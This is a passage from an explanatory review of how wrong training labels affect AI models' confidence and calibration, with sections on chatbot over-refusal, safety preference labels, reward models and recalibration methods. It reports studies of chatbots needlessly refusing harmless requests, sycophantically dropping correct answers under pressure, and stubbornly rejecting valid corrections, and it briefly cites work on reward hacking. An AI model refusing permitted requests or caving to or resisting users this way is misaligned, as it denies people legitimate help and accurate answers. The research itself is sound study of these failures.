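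The two results are compatible if refusal examples make the problem worse but aren't necessary for it. Even the models that Kim and Kim trained on explanations alone failed to answer 25% to 29% of the harmless requests in the table. Similarity between requests could explain these remaining failures, since a penalty learned on harmful requests would carry over to harmless requests that resemble them, just as a refusal does.

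### Refused requests are often close to the training data

Most of this evidence concerns requests that closely resemble harmful ones in the training data. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) took the numbers that several models compute internally for each request, reduced them to two dimensions and plotted them. Harmless and harmful requests formed separate clusters, and needlessly refused ones often lay near the boundary between them.

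The phone assistant has the opposite problem at the new gym, where no training example is close. A learner whose uncertainty grows with distance would ask for a label there, but distance would not make it doubt a refusal when the training data contain many similar requests that were refused. To handle the python question, the learner would have to distinguish more finely between similar requests.

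However, benchmarks exaggerate this closeness because their makers deliberately write harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The benchmarks provide little evidence about how often models refuse requests that are simply unusual, and the maths result suggests that models can refuse these too.

### Wrong labels in safety data

Many labels in public datasets for safety training are unsuited to that purpose. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to check two popular collections of preference labels. For safety training, the preferred answer in each pair should be safe and the rejected one unsafe. The model classified 82.2% of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF as safe.

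Most of these labels are correct for the question annotators answered, but they can still be wrong for what a developer wants to teach the model. PKU-SafeRLHF records which of two answers is safer, and both can be harmful. In HH-RLHF, a rejected answer is one that people found less helpful, and it may well be the safer of the two.

These labels may well reduce refusals, if they affect them at all, because labelling a harmful answer as better than a more cautious one trains a model to comply. Kumar and colleagues did not test this, because they removed the unsuitable pairs before all their main experiments.

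Refusals also turn up in data meant to teach models to be helpful. *CompOrca* (2026) searched 4.23 million rows of the OpenOrca dataset for answers that don't do what the request asks. Each of five automated passes flagged between 2.7% and 3.2% of the rows, but all five agreed on only 1.28%, or about 54,000 rows. Some of these answers are surely justified, for instance when the request can't be fulfilled, but a refusal paired with a reasonable request is clearly a wrong label.

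Labels like these would allow a direct test. One could fine-tune copies of a model on data in which 0%, 1%, 3% or 10% of harmless requests are answered with a refusal, then measure needless refusals and confidence on new requests. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind with random errors at a known rate.

The nearest thing to it is an experiment in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026), which labelled the same 465 pairs of answers by two methods. In both, a language model described the request and the answers, noting for instance the topic and whether an answer was a refusal, and fixed rules turned the descriptions into a preference. The first method described the request afresh with each answer, so it could describe one request in two different ways, while the second described each request only once. The two methods preferred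 opposite answers for 65 of the pairs.

The researchers trained Google's Gemma-4-12B on each set of labels, with five random seeds. The model refused 43.8% of 1,319 harmless requests after training on the first set and 40.8% after training on the second. This difference was too large to be explained by variation between seeds. The refusal rate for harmful requests hardly differed.

Lyu and Rahmani also asked the same language model for a direct verdict on each answer and trained Gemma on the resulting labels. These labels differed from the second method's on 93 of the 443 pairs that could be compared. The trained models refused 45.6% and 40.5% of the harmless requests.

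The labels that led to fewer needless refusals favoured refusals more often, in 84 of the 443 pairs, compared with only 11 for the direct verdicts. Perhaps a model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones better when the labels favour refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. That would fit the success of the 248 matched examples, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

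These comparisons show that changing a modest number of preference labels can change how often a model refuses harmless requests. They don't show what random errors would do, because the reversed labels came from a different reading of the request, and nobody knows which set has more correct labels. The experiment also measured refusals, not confidence, so we can't tell from it whether over-confidence contributed to the change.

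### Wrong preference labels and the confidence of reward models

Developers train a chatbot using scores from a reward model, which usually learns to score answers from preference labels. The gap between two answers' scores determines the probability that one is better, by the same formula as in a two-class classifier, so label noise should have the same two effects. A reward model that matches the frequencies of the noisy labels would tend to be under-confident, and one that memorises every label would tend to be over-confident. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) describes the first case for a method that trains the chatbot directly on preferences, where assuming that a share ε of the labels are flipped amounts to aiming for a probability of 1 − ε.

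*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives some reason to expect memorisation in practice. It finds noise throughout public preference datasets, whoever supplied the labels, and reports that reward models tend to memorise the wrong patterns. The noise depends on the example, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests. This disagreement isn't always error, and some pairs may have no clean label.

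Researchers often corrupt preference labels on purpose. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to swap the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of pairs. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on clean labels chose the better answer 84% of the time on one benchmark. Accuracy was still 76% when half of the training labels were replaced with arbitrary ones, but fell to 53%, close to guessing, when all of them were. These figures don't measure confidence, which can change a great deal while accuracy stays almost the same, as happened with the text classifier Laya.

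Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that accuracy and calibration were strongly but not perfectly correlated across reward models.

*SCOPE* (2026) measured how label noise affects a system's willingness to decide, and the noise made the system more cautious. The system uses a language model to judge pairs of answers and accepts a judgement only if the model's confidence is above a threshold. It sets the threshold using labelled examples, aiming to keep errors among accepted judgements below 10%. When the researchers flipped up to 20% of those labels, some correct judgements looked like mistakes and the threshold rose. The true error rate fell, but the system accepted fewer judgements, and in many cases almost none. The judge was already trained, so the noise affected only the threshold, and the result doesn't show what happens when a reward model learns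 from wrong labels.

None of these experiments measures how label noise in the reward model's training data affects the finished chatbot's confidence. Wrong preference labels could plausibly make chatbots either overconfident or less confident, for the same reasons as with classifiers.

### Asking what the user means

Zhang and colleagues argue that ambiguity is a major cause of needless refusals, because many requests have one safe reading and one unsafe one. In those cases, the model could ask which the user meant instead of refusing.

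The training answers name both readings, answer the safe one in detail, explain the concern about the other and encourage the user to clarify. Fine-tuning on them substantially reduced needless refusals. But a model trained this way answers first and invites clarification afterwards, whereas the phone assistant requests a label before it settles on an answer. The benchmark sorts responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers, so it doesn't measure how often a model asks a useful question.

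The comparison with skeptical learning is also loose because a chatbot needn't have a rule for when to ask questions. In skeptical learning, an explicit rule makes the learner ask when its confidence is low, so a learner that is wrongly confident doesn't ask. A chatbot may be unsure what the user means and still not ask, because its training examples contained few questions. To find out whether label noise matters here, one would have to corrupt the labels and then count both the questions a model asks and the ambiguous requests it answers without asking.

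### Holding on to a wrong answer

Research on disagreements between chatbots and users has mostly studied sycophancy, in which the model gives way too easily, rather than needless disputes. Many researchers have blamed preference labels, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on three models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. In one test, the models dropped a correct answer when a user objected 59% to 78% of the time before fine-tuning, 51% to 61% after fine-tuning on example answers and 45% to 64% after preference training. Across three benchmarks and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. Wrong preference labels are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of sycophancy in these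 models. The study compared stages of training and did not corrupt any labels, so it can't rule out a smaller effect from wrong labels.

Models also differ greatly in how firmly they hold an answer. *Certainty robustness* (2026) reports how three commercial models responded when told "You are wrong!" after every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 131 correct answers to 49, because it dropped 93 correct ones and fixed only 11 mistakes. GPT-5.2 went from 133 to 114, and Gemini 3 Pro rarely gave up a correct answer. Newer models have since replaced all three, but these differences show that models don't share a single tendency to cave or to insist.

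Training a model to resist pressure can make it reject corrections from users who are right, which is close to the needless disputes discussed here. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) used 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. A simulated user suggested the correct answer to each, adding "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections.

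*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures in the same models. When a model's first answer was right, a simulated user proposed a wrong one without giving a reason. When the first answer was wrong, the user supplied a reference note supporting the correct one. Before any extra training, four small models gave up between 17% and 74% of their correct answers on average, and corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong ones. They corrected only 40% to 56% when the user presented the same note as her own opinion.

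The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama 3.1 gave up correct answers 33 percentage points less often, but it also accepted supported corrections 54 points less often. On questions about little-known people and things, however, the same training made the model better at both keeping correct answers and accepting supported corrections.

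The training examples in this experiment were correct, since the model should have kept its answers. But the user was wrong in all of them, so a model could learn that users who object are usually wrong. When Ma and colleagues added examples in which the user had good evidence, Llama 3.1 showed a trade-off on one of four datasets instead of three. For Qwen3, which already resisted pressure well, mixed training mostly failed to improve both behaviours. A one-sided selection of correct examples can thus make a model stubborn even without label noise.

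Part of the trade-off may come from how researchers run the tests. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that when a model has to reply briefly, the same tendency drives both caving and self-correction, so suppressing one suppresses the other. When the model has room to reason, the two separate, and in most settings tested the models corrected more mistakes than they introduced. The models answered multiple-choice questions and had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

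None of these studies of disputes adds wrong labels at a known rate. They show that training can make a model give in too much or too little, but the idea that label noise has this effect still rests on the analogy with skeptical learning.

The harm a mistaken objection does also depends on whether the user disputes it. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) examined conversations in which an assistant disagreed with a real person. People pushed back on 19.3% of the objections that a language model judged correct and 23.8% of those it judged incorrect. When a second language model judged a sample of 150 objections, the figures were 14% and 27%. By either measure, people did not dispute roughly three-quarters of the assistant's mistaken objections. A simulated user in the same study disputed 49% of the incorrect ones, so tests with simulated users may overstate how often people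 catch these mistakes.

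## Methods for measuring and correcting confidence when labels are wrong

Most classifier experiments measured confidence against clean test labels, which the researchers had because they added the noise themselves. A company testing a phone assistant, or a hospital testing an X-ray classifier, often has only test labels that are no better than the training labels. A correction based on such labels can make a well-calibrated learner under-confident.

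### How wrong test labels distort the measurement

Suppose the assistant only has to decide whether its user is at home or away. It gives 1,000 readings a confidence of 0.9 and is right about 900 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. The user's answers serve as test labels, and 20% of them are wrong. Her answer matches the assistant's on the 900 × 0.8 = 720 readings where both are right and the 100 × 0.2 = 20 where both are wrong. The measured accuracy is 0.74, so the assistant appears over-confident by 0.16.

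Ordinary recalibration would lower the model's confidence to 0.74, which is 0.16 too low. Collecting more of the user's answers wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of 0.74 more precise.

If the noise rate is known, one can undo its effect. With two classes and a noise rate δ, the measured accuracy is (1 − δ) × A + δ × (1 − A), where A is the true accuracy. Solving for A gives (0.74 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.9. With K classes and symmetric noise, a wrong answer matches a wrong label less often, because both have to pick the same wrong class:

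A = (measured accuracy − δ/(K − 1)) / (1 − δ − δ/(K − 1))

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Coby Penso, applies this formula to each confidence group and compares the result with the group's mean confidence. This requires knowing what share of the labels are wrong, but not which ones.

The correction makes chance errors larger because it divides by a number below 1. The table continues the two-class example, assuming a true accuracy of 0.9 and an exactly known noise rate. For a group of 100 clean labels, the typical chance error would be 0.03.

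| Wrong labels | Measured accuracy | Typical chance error after correction, 100 labels | Noisy labels worth one clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.07 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.12 | 16 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.25 | 68 |

With 20% noise, carefully checking 100 labels gives as much information as correcting for the noise in about 600 unchecked labels. At 40% noise, the correction is of little use unless labels are very cheap.

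A wrong estimate of the noise rate also makes the corrected accuracy wrong. If the true rate is 20%, assuming 10% can give a corrected accuracy of 0.80 instead of 0.90, and assuming 30% then gives 1.1, which is impossible. However, when Penso varied the assumed rate around a true rate of 20%, the correction still did much better than ignoring the noise for a wide range of assumed rates.

### Mistakes that depend on the class

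Labels from the student who reports 30% of his "elsewhere" half hours as "university" need a different correction. Leaving "home" aside, suppose the assistant makes 100 predictions with similar confidence. It answers "university" 60 times and is right 50 times, and it answers "elsewhere" 40 times and is always right, so its accuracy is 90%. The student mislabels 3 of the 10 half hours that the assistant wrongly called "university", which raises the matches there from 50 to 53. He also mislabels 12 of the 40 that it correctly called "elsewhere", which lowers the matches there from 40 to 28. His labels therefore match only 81 of the 100 answers.

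To recover the true accuracy, one has to count the recorded labels separately for each answer. The "university" answers have 7 labels of "elsewhere" and the "elsewhere" answers have 28. Only 70% of "elsewhere" labels survive, so dividing by 0.7 gives the clean counts, 10 and 40. The other 50 labels are "university", and the accuracy is again 90%. Penso writes the general rule as

A = trace(M P⁻¹)

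where M is a table with the share of the group that has each combination of answer and recorded label, P is the transition matrix, and the trace adds up the entries where answer and label agree.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, correct the labels themselves. Their method is for yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a disease, and the prediction is the probability of "yes". Let a be the probability that an annotator says "yes" when the clean label is "no", and b the probability that she says "yes" when it is "yes". Her answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the method replaces it with

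corrected label = (answer − a)/(b − a)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, a "yes" becomes 1.33 and a "no" becomes −0.33. These numbers make no sense for a single X-ray, but their average is right. If 74% of the answers in a group are "yes", the average is 0.74 × 1.33 − 0.26 × 0.33 = 0.9. The noise-corrected ECE is then

NC-ECE = sum over groups g of (n_g / N) × | mean corrected label_g − mean prediction_g |

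With several annotators, one averages their corrected labels for each example and can give the more reliable annotators more weight.

### Estimating the error rates

Someone without clean labels usually doesn't know the rates a and b. If an annotator says "yes" 60% of the time, the disease may be common or she may be too quick to diagnose it, and it's impossible to tell which from her answers alone. Hanada and Futami estimate the rates from how often annotators agree.

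One method for two annotators splits the examples into a group with low predictions and a group with high ones. It records how often the first annotator says "yes" in each group, how often the second does and how often both do. That gives six observed figures for six unknowns, namely two error rates for each annotator and the true share of "yes" in each group.

Suppose both annotators have a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, and 80% of the high half are truly "yes". Each annotator says "yes" to 68% of that half, and both say "yes" to 52%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" to only 46%. They agree more often because they are responding to the same X-ray, and the size of this extra agreement shows how closely they follow the truth.

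With three or more annotators, the pattern of their answers is enough to estimate each annotator's error rates without the predictions. The usual method starts with rough guesses at the clean labels, estimates the error rates from them, uses those rates to improve the guesses, and repeats.

These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Annotators must make their mistakes independently of one another, given the clean label and the prediction, and each annotator must be better than chance. For a given clean label, the error rate must also be the same whether the prediction is high or low. Human mistakes often violate this last condition, because people mislabel ambiguous examples more often and a classifier's predictions tend to be less extreme on those examples.

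The phone assistant has only one annotator, its user. It could ask her about the same half hour twice and treat her answers as if they came from two annotators. This might work if her mistakes are one-off slips, but a student who calls the bar "university" both times would look more reliable than he is. A map of university buildings could serve as the second annotator instead, but the map and the learner would both rely on GPS, so they might make the same mistakes.

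Either correction can fail badly when the assistant and the user make the same mistakes. Suppose the assistant is right about 80% of readings, and the user mislabels exactly the 20% that it gets wrong. The measured accuracy is then 1, and the two-class formula gives (1 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.33. Penso's method caps values at 1, so it estimates the accuracy as 1 instead of 0.8 and hides the impossible value that would have revealed the problem. This is plausible, because a learner trained on one person's consistent mistakes may well copy them.

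NC-ECE worked well in simulations where the assumptions held. Hanada and Futami used three annotators with error rates between 6% and 18%. With 8,000 examples, the average error in the ECE was between 0.004 and 0.013 when they used the same examples to estimate both the error rates and the ECE. A majority vote was sometimes about as good, probably because it is wrong only 3% or 4% of the time with annotators this accurate.

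They also tested the methods on CIFAR-10 pictures with three human labels each, reduced to "animal" or "vehicle", where the assumptions may not hold. Recalibrating to the annotators' average answers lowered the ECE measured against those answers from 2.8% to 0.45%, but raised the ECE measured against the original CIFAR-10 labels. The corrected method raised the ECE against the annotators' answers and lowered it against the original labels. NC-ECE, which doesn't use the original labels, came close to the ECE measured against them and moved in the same direction.

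Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, studied examples where people really do differ, and compared fitting confidence to majority votes with fitting it to the full distribution of answers. Fitting to majority votes gave worse probabilities in all nine combinations of model and data, by 0.002 to 0.134 on the Brier score, a squared-error measure. If 60% of people see a cat and 40% a dog, a majority vote records "cat" every time, which would tend to push confidence too high. Random mistakes in single labels push it too low, so the right correction depends on which kind of disagreement the data contain.

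### Recalibration after training

Temperature scaling, the standard correction after training, divides a network's scores by a constant fitted to held-out examples. Wrong labels among those examples make the constant too high, as may have happened with Laya in Khan and Misri's experiment.

Penso proposes choosing the temperature that minimises the gap between confidence and the corrected accuracy. The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks trained on clean labels, with 20% symmetric noise in the held-back labels. The figures are percentages, calculated on clean test labels using a version of ECE with equal-sized groups.

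| Images | No correction | Ordinary scaling, clean labels | Ordinary scaling, noisy labels | Noise-robust scaling, noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 |
| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 2.0 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 2.2 | 13.0 | 2.4 |

With noisy labels, ordinary scaling was worse than no scaling on all three image datasets. The noise-robust version did almost as well as scaling with clean labels, but Penso supplied it with the exact noise rate.

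In a more realistic test, the training labels were also noisy and the method had to estimate the transition matrix. With 20% noise, the noise-robust method had an error of 2.6% on colon tissue, compared with 12.3% for ordinary scaling and 3.4% for no correction. On skin lesions, its error was 6.5%, compared with 19.1% for ordinary scaling and 4.8% for no correction.

The matrix estimate failed on the chest X-rays, more than 60% of which show no disease. With 5% noise, the noise-robust method had an error of 12.8%, compared with 5.9% for ordinary scaling. Penso knows of no reliable way to estimate the matrix when one class is so common. The phone assistant would face the same problem, since students mostly answer "home".

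Ordinary scaling with noisy labels can still help a learner that is badly over-confident. Suppose a two-class learner has a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.7, and 20% of the held-back labels are wrong. Its measured accuracy is 0.62, so scaling lowers its confidence to about 0.62. The learner was over-confident by 0.29 and is now under-confident by only 0.08. Something like this probably happened with a balanced subset of the chest X-rays, where ordinary scaling cut the error from 21.3% to 10.5% with 20% noise.

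Hanada and Futami recalibrate by replacing the recorded labels in the cross-entropy loss with their corrected labels. They also test a simpler method, fixed-bin recalibration, which replaces every prediction in a group with the group's average corrected label. They train several kinds of classifier on four sets of records, then simulate two to four annotators for the held-back examples. The table shows ECE, in percent, measured against the original labels of separate test examples.

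| Records | No correction | Temperature, noisy labels | Temperature, corrected labels | Fixed-bin, noisy labels | Fixed-bin, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 15.3 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

On MEPS, temperature scaling did harm even with corrected labels. With two classes, a temperature can only move predictions towards 0.5 or away from it. If a classifier predicts 0.6 for cases that are "yes" 40% of the time, no temperature can lower the prediction to 0.4, but a fixed-bin method can. Also, Hanada and Futami's guarantee applies to the corrected loss, and a lower loss doesn't always mean a lower ECE.

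A single temperature also fails when some classes are noisier than others, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues with 30% noise in half the classes. Their class-wise method chooses a separate temperature for each predicted class. The table compares the overall ECE with the highest ECE for any predicted class, both in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: worst class | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: worst class |
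|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.8 | 36.8 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| One temperature | 3.6 | 32.7 | 3.7 | 13.9 |
| One temperature per class | 3.2 | 23.7 | 1.2 | 5.5 |

Overall ECE on CIFAR-100 was low, but calibration errors in individual classes were very large. The class-wise method reduced them only partly, perhaps because it had only about 50 held-out images to fit each temperature. Those images had clean labels. If their labels had contained the same noise as the training labels, each temperature would have adapted to its class's noise rate, and the noisy classes could have ended up even less confident.

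To check a recalibration, one can relabel a sample independently, drop the examples on which the labels disagree and see if the result changes. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* did this for Laya, using a second language model, and the conclusion held after 37 doubtful examples were removed. However, this method also removes hard examples that are correctly labelled. The remaining examples may be easier than average, which would make confidence look more justified than it is.

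### Giving less weight to labels the model contradicts

Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, propose a method that needs neither clean labels nor a noise rate. It builds on isotonic regression, which replaces a classifier's probabilities with the observed label frequencies at each level, subject to the rule that a higher input never gets a lower output. LWCal changes how much each held-back label counts. The weight depends on the loss ℓ, which is −log of the probability that the classifier gave to the recorded label:

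weight = σ( −(ℓ − m) / (1.4826 × s) ), but never below 0.05

σ converts a score into a probability, m is the median loss and s is the median distance of the losses from m. A label to which the classifier gives a very low probability therefore has little influence.

A second version has a gate for very noisy data, which measures the share of labels that contradict the classifier's answers. As that share rises from 29% to 41%, the output moves gradually back to the original probability, and it stays there at higher shares.

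Liu and colleagues tested both versions on nine two-class datasets with wrong labels in both the training and the held-back data. The table gives the ECE of random forests on clean test labels.

| Wrong labels | No correction | Isotonic regression | LWCal | LWCal with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.158 | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.074 | 0.075 |
| 30% | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.127 | 0.159 |
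| 40% | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.198 | 0.200 |

LWCal was clearly better than isotonic regression at up to 30% noise, but at 40% it was worse than no correction. Its advantage also depends on the mistakes being fairly even in both directions. With symmetric noise, its average ECE was 0.080, compared with 0.151 for isotonic regression. When most of the mistakes turned "yes" into "no", the two methods were about the same, at 0.146 and 0.144.

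LWCal relies on the classifier more than on the labels, but the classifier may be wrong. In the earlier café example, the classifier is right. The clean label is always "elsewhere", and the assistant predicts "elsewhere" with a confidence of 0.8, but 200 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. If the 800 correct labels get a weight of 0.5 and the wrong ones 0.05, the new confidence is 400/(400 + 10) = 0.98, which removes nearly all of the under-confidence.

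Now suppose the assistant answers "university" with a confidence of 0.99 for 100 readings from the edge of campus, and is right about only 60. All the labels are clean. If the median loss in the whole dataset is 0.2 and s is 0.15, the 60 labels that agree with the answer get a weight of 0.70 and the 40 that disagree get 0.05. The new confidence is 42/(42 + 2) = 0.95. Plain isotonic regression would have lowered the confidence to 0.60, the correct value.

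LWCal can thus entrench the errors of an over-confident classifier. In both examples, a minority of labels contradict a fairly confident answer, and the data don't show whether the answer or those labels are right. The gate wouldn't help at the edge of campus. If readings from there are a small part of the data, the overall share of contradictions stays below 29%, so the gate stays closed, and opening it would move the confidence back towards 0.99.

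Liu and colleagues tested part of this worry by checking whether LWCal ignored the rarer class in each dataset. The rarer class's ECE fell from 0.384 to 0.302, but the ECE gap between the classes grew from 0.140 to 0.223. They also report that some forests were over-confident at certain levels and that LWCal brought them closer to calibration. LWCal raised the average ECE on only one dataset, which has many weakly informative features, so the classifier's disagreement with a label is weaker evidence that the label is wrong.

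Those classifiers were all ensembles of decision trees, which average their trees' outputs and so usually keep probabilities away from 0 and 1. A neural network that has memorised its training labels would be a harder test, since its confidence can be close to 1 whether it is right or wrong. Liu and colleagues make no claim about inputs unlike the training data, where the danger is probably greatest. An assistant that is sure it is at the university when it is at the new gym would give the user's correct answers almost no weight, much like the simulated learner that discarded conflicting answers.

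### Why noise-robust losses don't guarantee calibration

Some methods are meant to prevent the problem during training. One is to use a noise-robust loss, which is minimised by the same predictions whether or not the labels are noisy. The standard example is mean absolute error, which for two classes is 2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability given to the recorded label.

At the bus stop on the edge of campus, the clean label is "university" 70% of the time. If the learner gives "university" a probability p, its average loss is 1.4 − 0.8p, which is lowest when p is 1. With 20% of labels flipped, the recorded label is "university" 62% of the time and the average loss is 1.24 − 0.48p, which is also lowest when p is 1. The learner therefore answers "university" with a confidence of 1 with or without noise. That answer is right 70% of the time, so the learner is over-confident by 0.3 in both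 cases. Training with cross-entropy would instead lead to a confidence of 0.7 with clean labels and 0.62 with noisy ones.

Olmin and Lindsten prove that this conflict is general. Cross-entropy is useful for calibration because its only best prediction is the label frequencies, which change with the noise. A loss whose best predictions never change therefore can't have those frequencies as its only best prediction. Olmin and Lindsten also show that symmetric losses, such as mean absolute error, don't guarantee even calibration, which is a weaker property. Where the clean label is never in doubt, as in the café example, a confidence of 1 happens to be correct.

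*Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) measured the calibration of two losses that lie between cross-entropy and a fully robust loss. Generalised cross-entropy reduces the influence of examples whose recorded label has a low predicted probability, and symmetric cross-entropy adds a noise-tolerant term to the ordinary loss. The table gives ECE averaged over three random seeds.

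| Loss | No added noise | 10% noise | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

At 20% noise, the model trained with generalised cross-entropy was the most accurate, with 46.2% of signs right, but also the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.37. Someone who chose a loss by accuracy alone would have picked it. The ECE doesn't show whether the model was over-confident or under-confident, since at that accuracy its average confidence could have been about 0.83 or about 0.09.

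### What early stopping buys

Early stopping often leaves a network under-confident. If its predicted probabilities are close to the noisy label frequencies when training stops, the under-confidence follows a known formula, and inverting that formula corrects it. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, a confidence of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.044)/0.556 = 1, which is correct when the clean label is certain. Inverting the formula can't correct a network that has memorised every training label, because its confidence is already 1 for both right and wrong answers.

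Early stopping needs held-back labels to show when accuracy peaks, but these labels can be noisy. Under symmetric noise, measured accuracy rises and falls with true accuracy, so with enough examples, noisy and clean labels give the same best stopping point. Choosing the stopping point by cross-entropy on noisy labels would instead favour the network whose predicted probabilities are closest to the noisy label frequencies.

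The correction can also be part of training. In tests with noisy training labels, Penso passed the network's probabilities through an estimated transition matrix before the loss compared them with the recorded labels, then removed the matrix after training to leave a network meant to predict clean labels. Early stopping is still necessary, because Feng and colleagues found that accuracy collapses after long training even when the correction uses the exact noise rates.

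### Dropout, ensembles and label correction

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction and averages the results of several passes. If five passes give the label "university" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the average is 0.77, so disagreement between passes lowers the confidence.

In *On the Robustness of Monte Carlo Dropout Trained with Noisy Labels*, Goel and Chen (2021) trained networks on digits and CIFAR-10 with 35% of the labels wrong. Networks with dropout memorised the noise more slowly and were more accurate on clean test labels. With dropout, 51% of the units in one layer of the digit network hardly responded to any image, compared with 9% without it. Goel and Chen think a network with fewer active units has less capacity to memorise wrong labels. They measured accuracy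 but not calibration, so the effect on confidence is a guess. Dropout probably reduces over-confidence from memorised labels, but it could make an under-confident network even less confident.

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks. *Noisy Deep Ensemble* (2025) makes the extra networks with little computation by adding random noise to the weights of a trained one. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this ensemble was better calibrated overall than a single network, but clearly worse than an ordinary ensemble of separately trained networks. The noise was added to the weights, not the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how wrong labels affect ensembles. If every network memorises the same wrong labels, they may all make the same mistakes with high confidence. Resampling the data for each network, as a random forest does for its trees, would partly avoid this.

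Label correction changes the training labels themselves. A common form replaces each recorded label with a mixture:

new target = (1 − t) × recorded label + t × network's prediction

where t is how much the method trusts the network. Suppose the recorded label is "university", the network gives "elsewhere" a probability of 0.9, and t is 0.8. The new target gives "elsewhere" a probability of 0.72. It makes sense to start with a low t and raise it as the network's predictions improve.

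Label noise makes label correction harder because an under-confident network produces vague targets and then learns to be vague. Some versions therefore sharpen the prediction with a temperature below 1 before mixing it into the target. This corrects under-confidence if the network's answers are mostly right. If the network is confidently wrong, label correction adds its mistakes to the training data. LWCal carries the same danger, but the damage from label correction is harder to undo.

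### Requirements and limits of each method

Recalibration relies on held-out examples, which normally resemble the training data, so a temperature that is right for readings from campus may be far off for readings from the gym. The distant inputs in the last column of the table include kinds of images that are absent from the training data.

| Method | What it needs to know about the noise | Direction of error it corrects | Tested on distant inputs? |
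|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary temperature scaling | nothing, but needs clean held-back labels | either; noisy labels push confidence too low | yes, and it made unfamiliar images harder to detect when fitted to familiar ones |
| Noise-robust temperature scaling | the noise rate or transition matrix | either | no |
| Recalibration with corrected labels | each annotator's error rates, or several annotators with independent mistakes | either, for two classes | no |
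| Class-wise temperature scaling | nothing, but needs clean held-back labels for every class | either, separately for each class | no |
| LWCal | nothing, but the classifier must be mostly right | mainly under-confidence; can preserve over-confidence | no |
| Noise-robust losses | that wrong labels are spread evenly | neither reliably; can cause over-confidence | no |
| Early stopping | nothing | over-confidence from memorised labels; often leaves under-confidence | yes, and it usually improved detection |
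| Training with a transition matrix | the matrix, or an estimate of it | under-confidence from matching noisy frequencies | yes; it helped with symmetric noise but not with human mistakes |
| Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles | nothing | probably over-confidence | not in the experiments described here |
| Label correction | nothing, but the network must be mostly right | under-confidence, if it sharpens predictions | related training methods only, with very mixed results |
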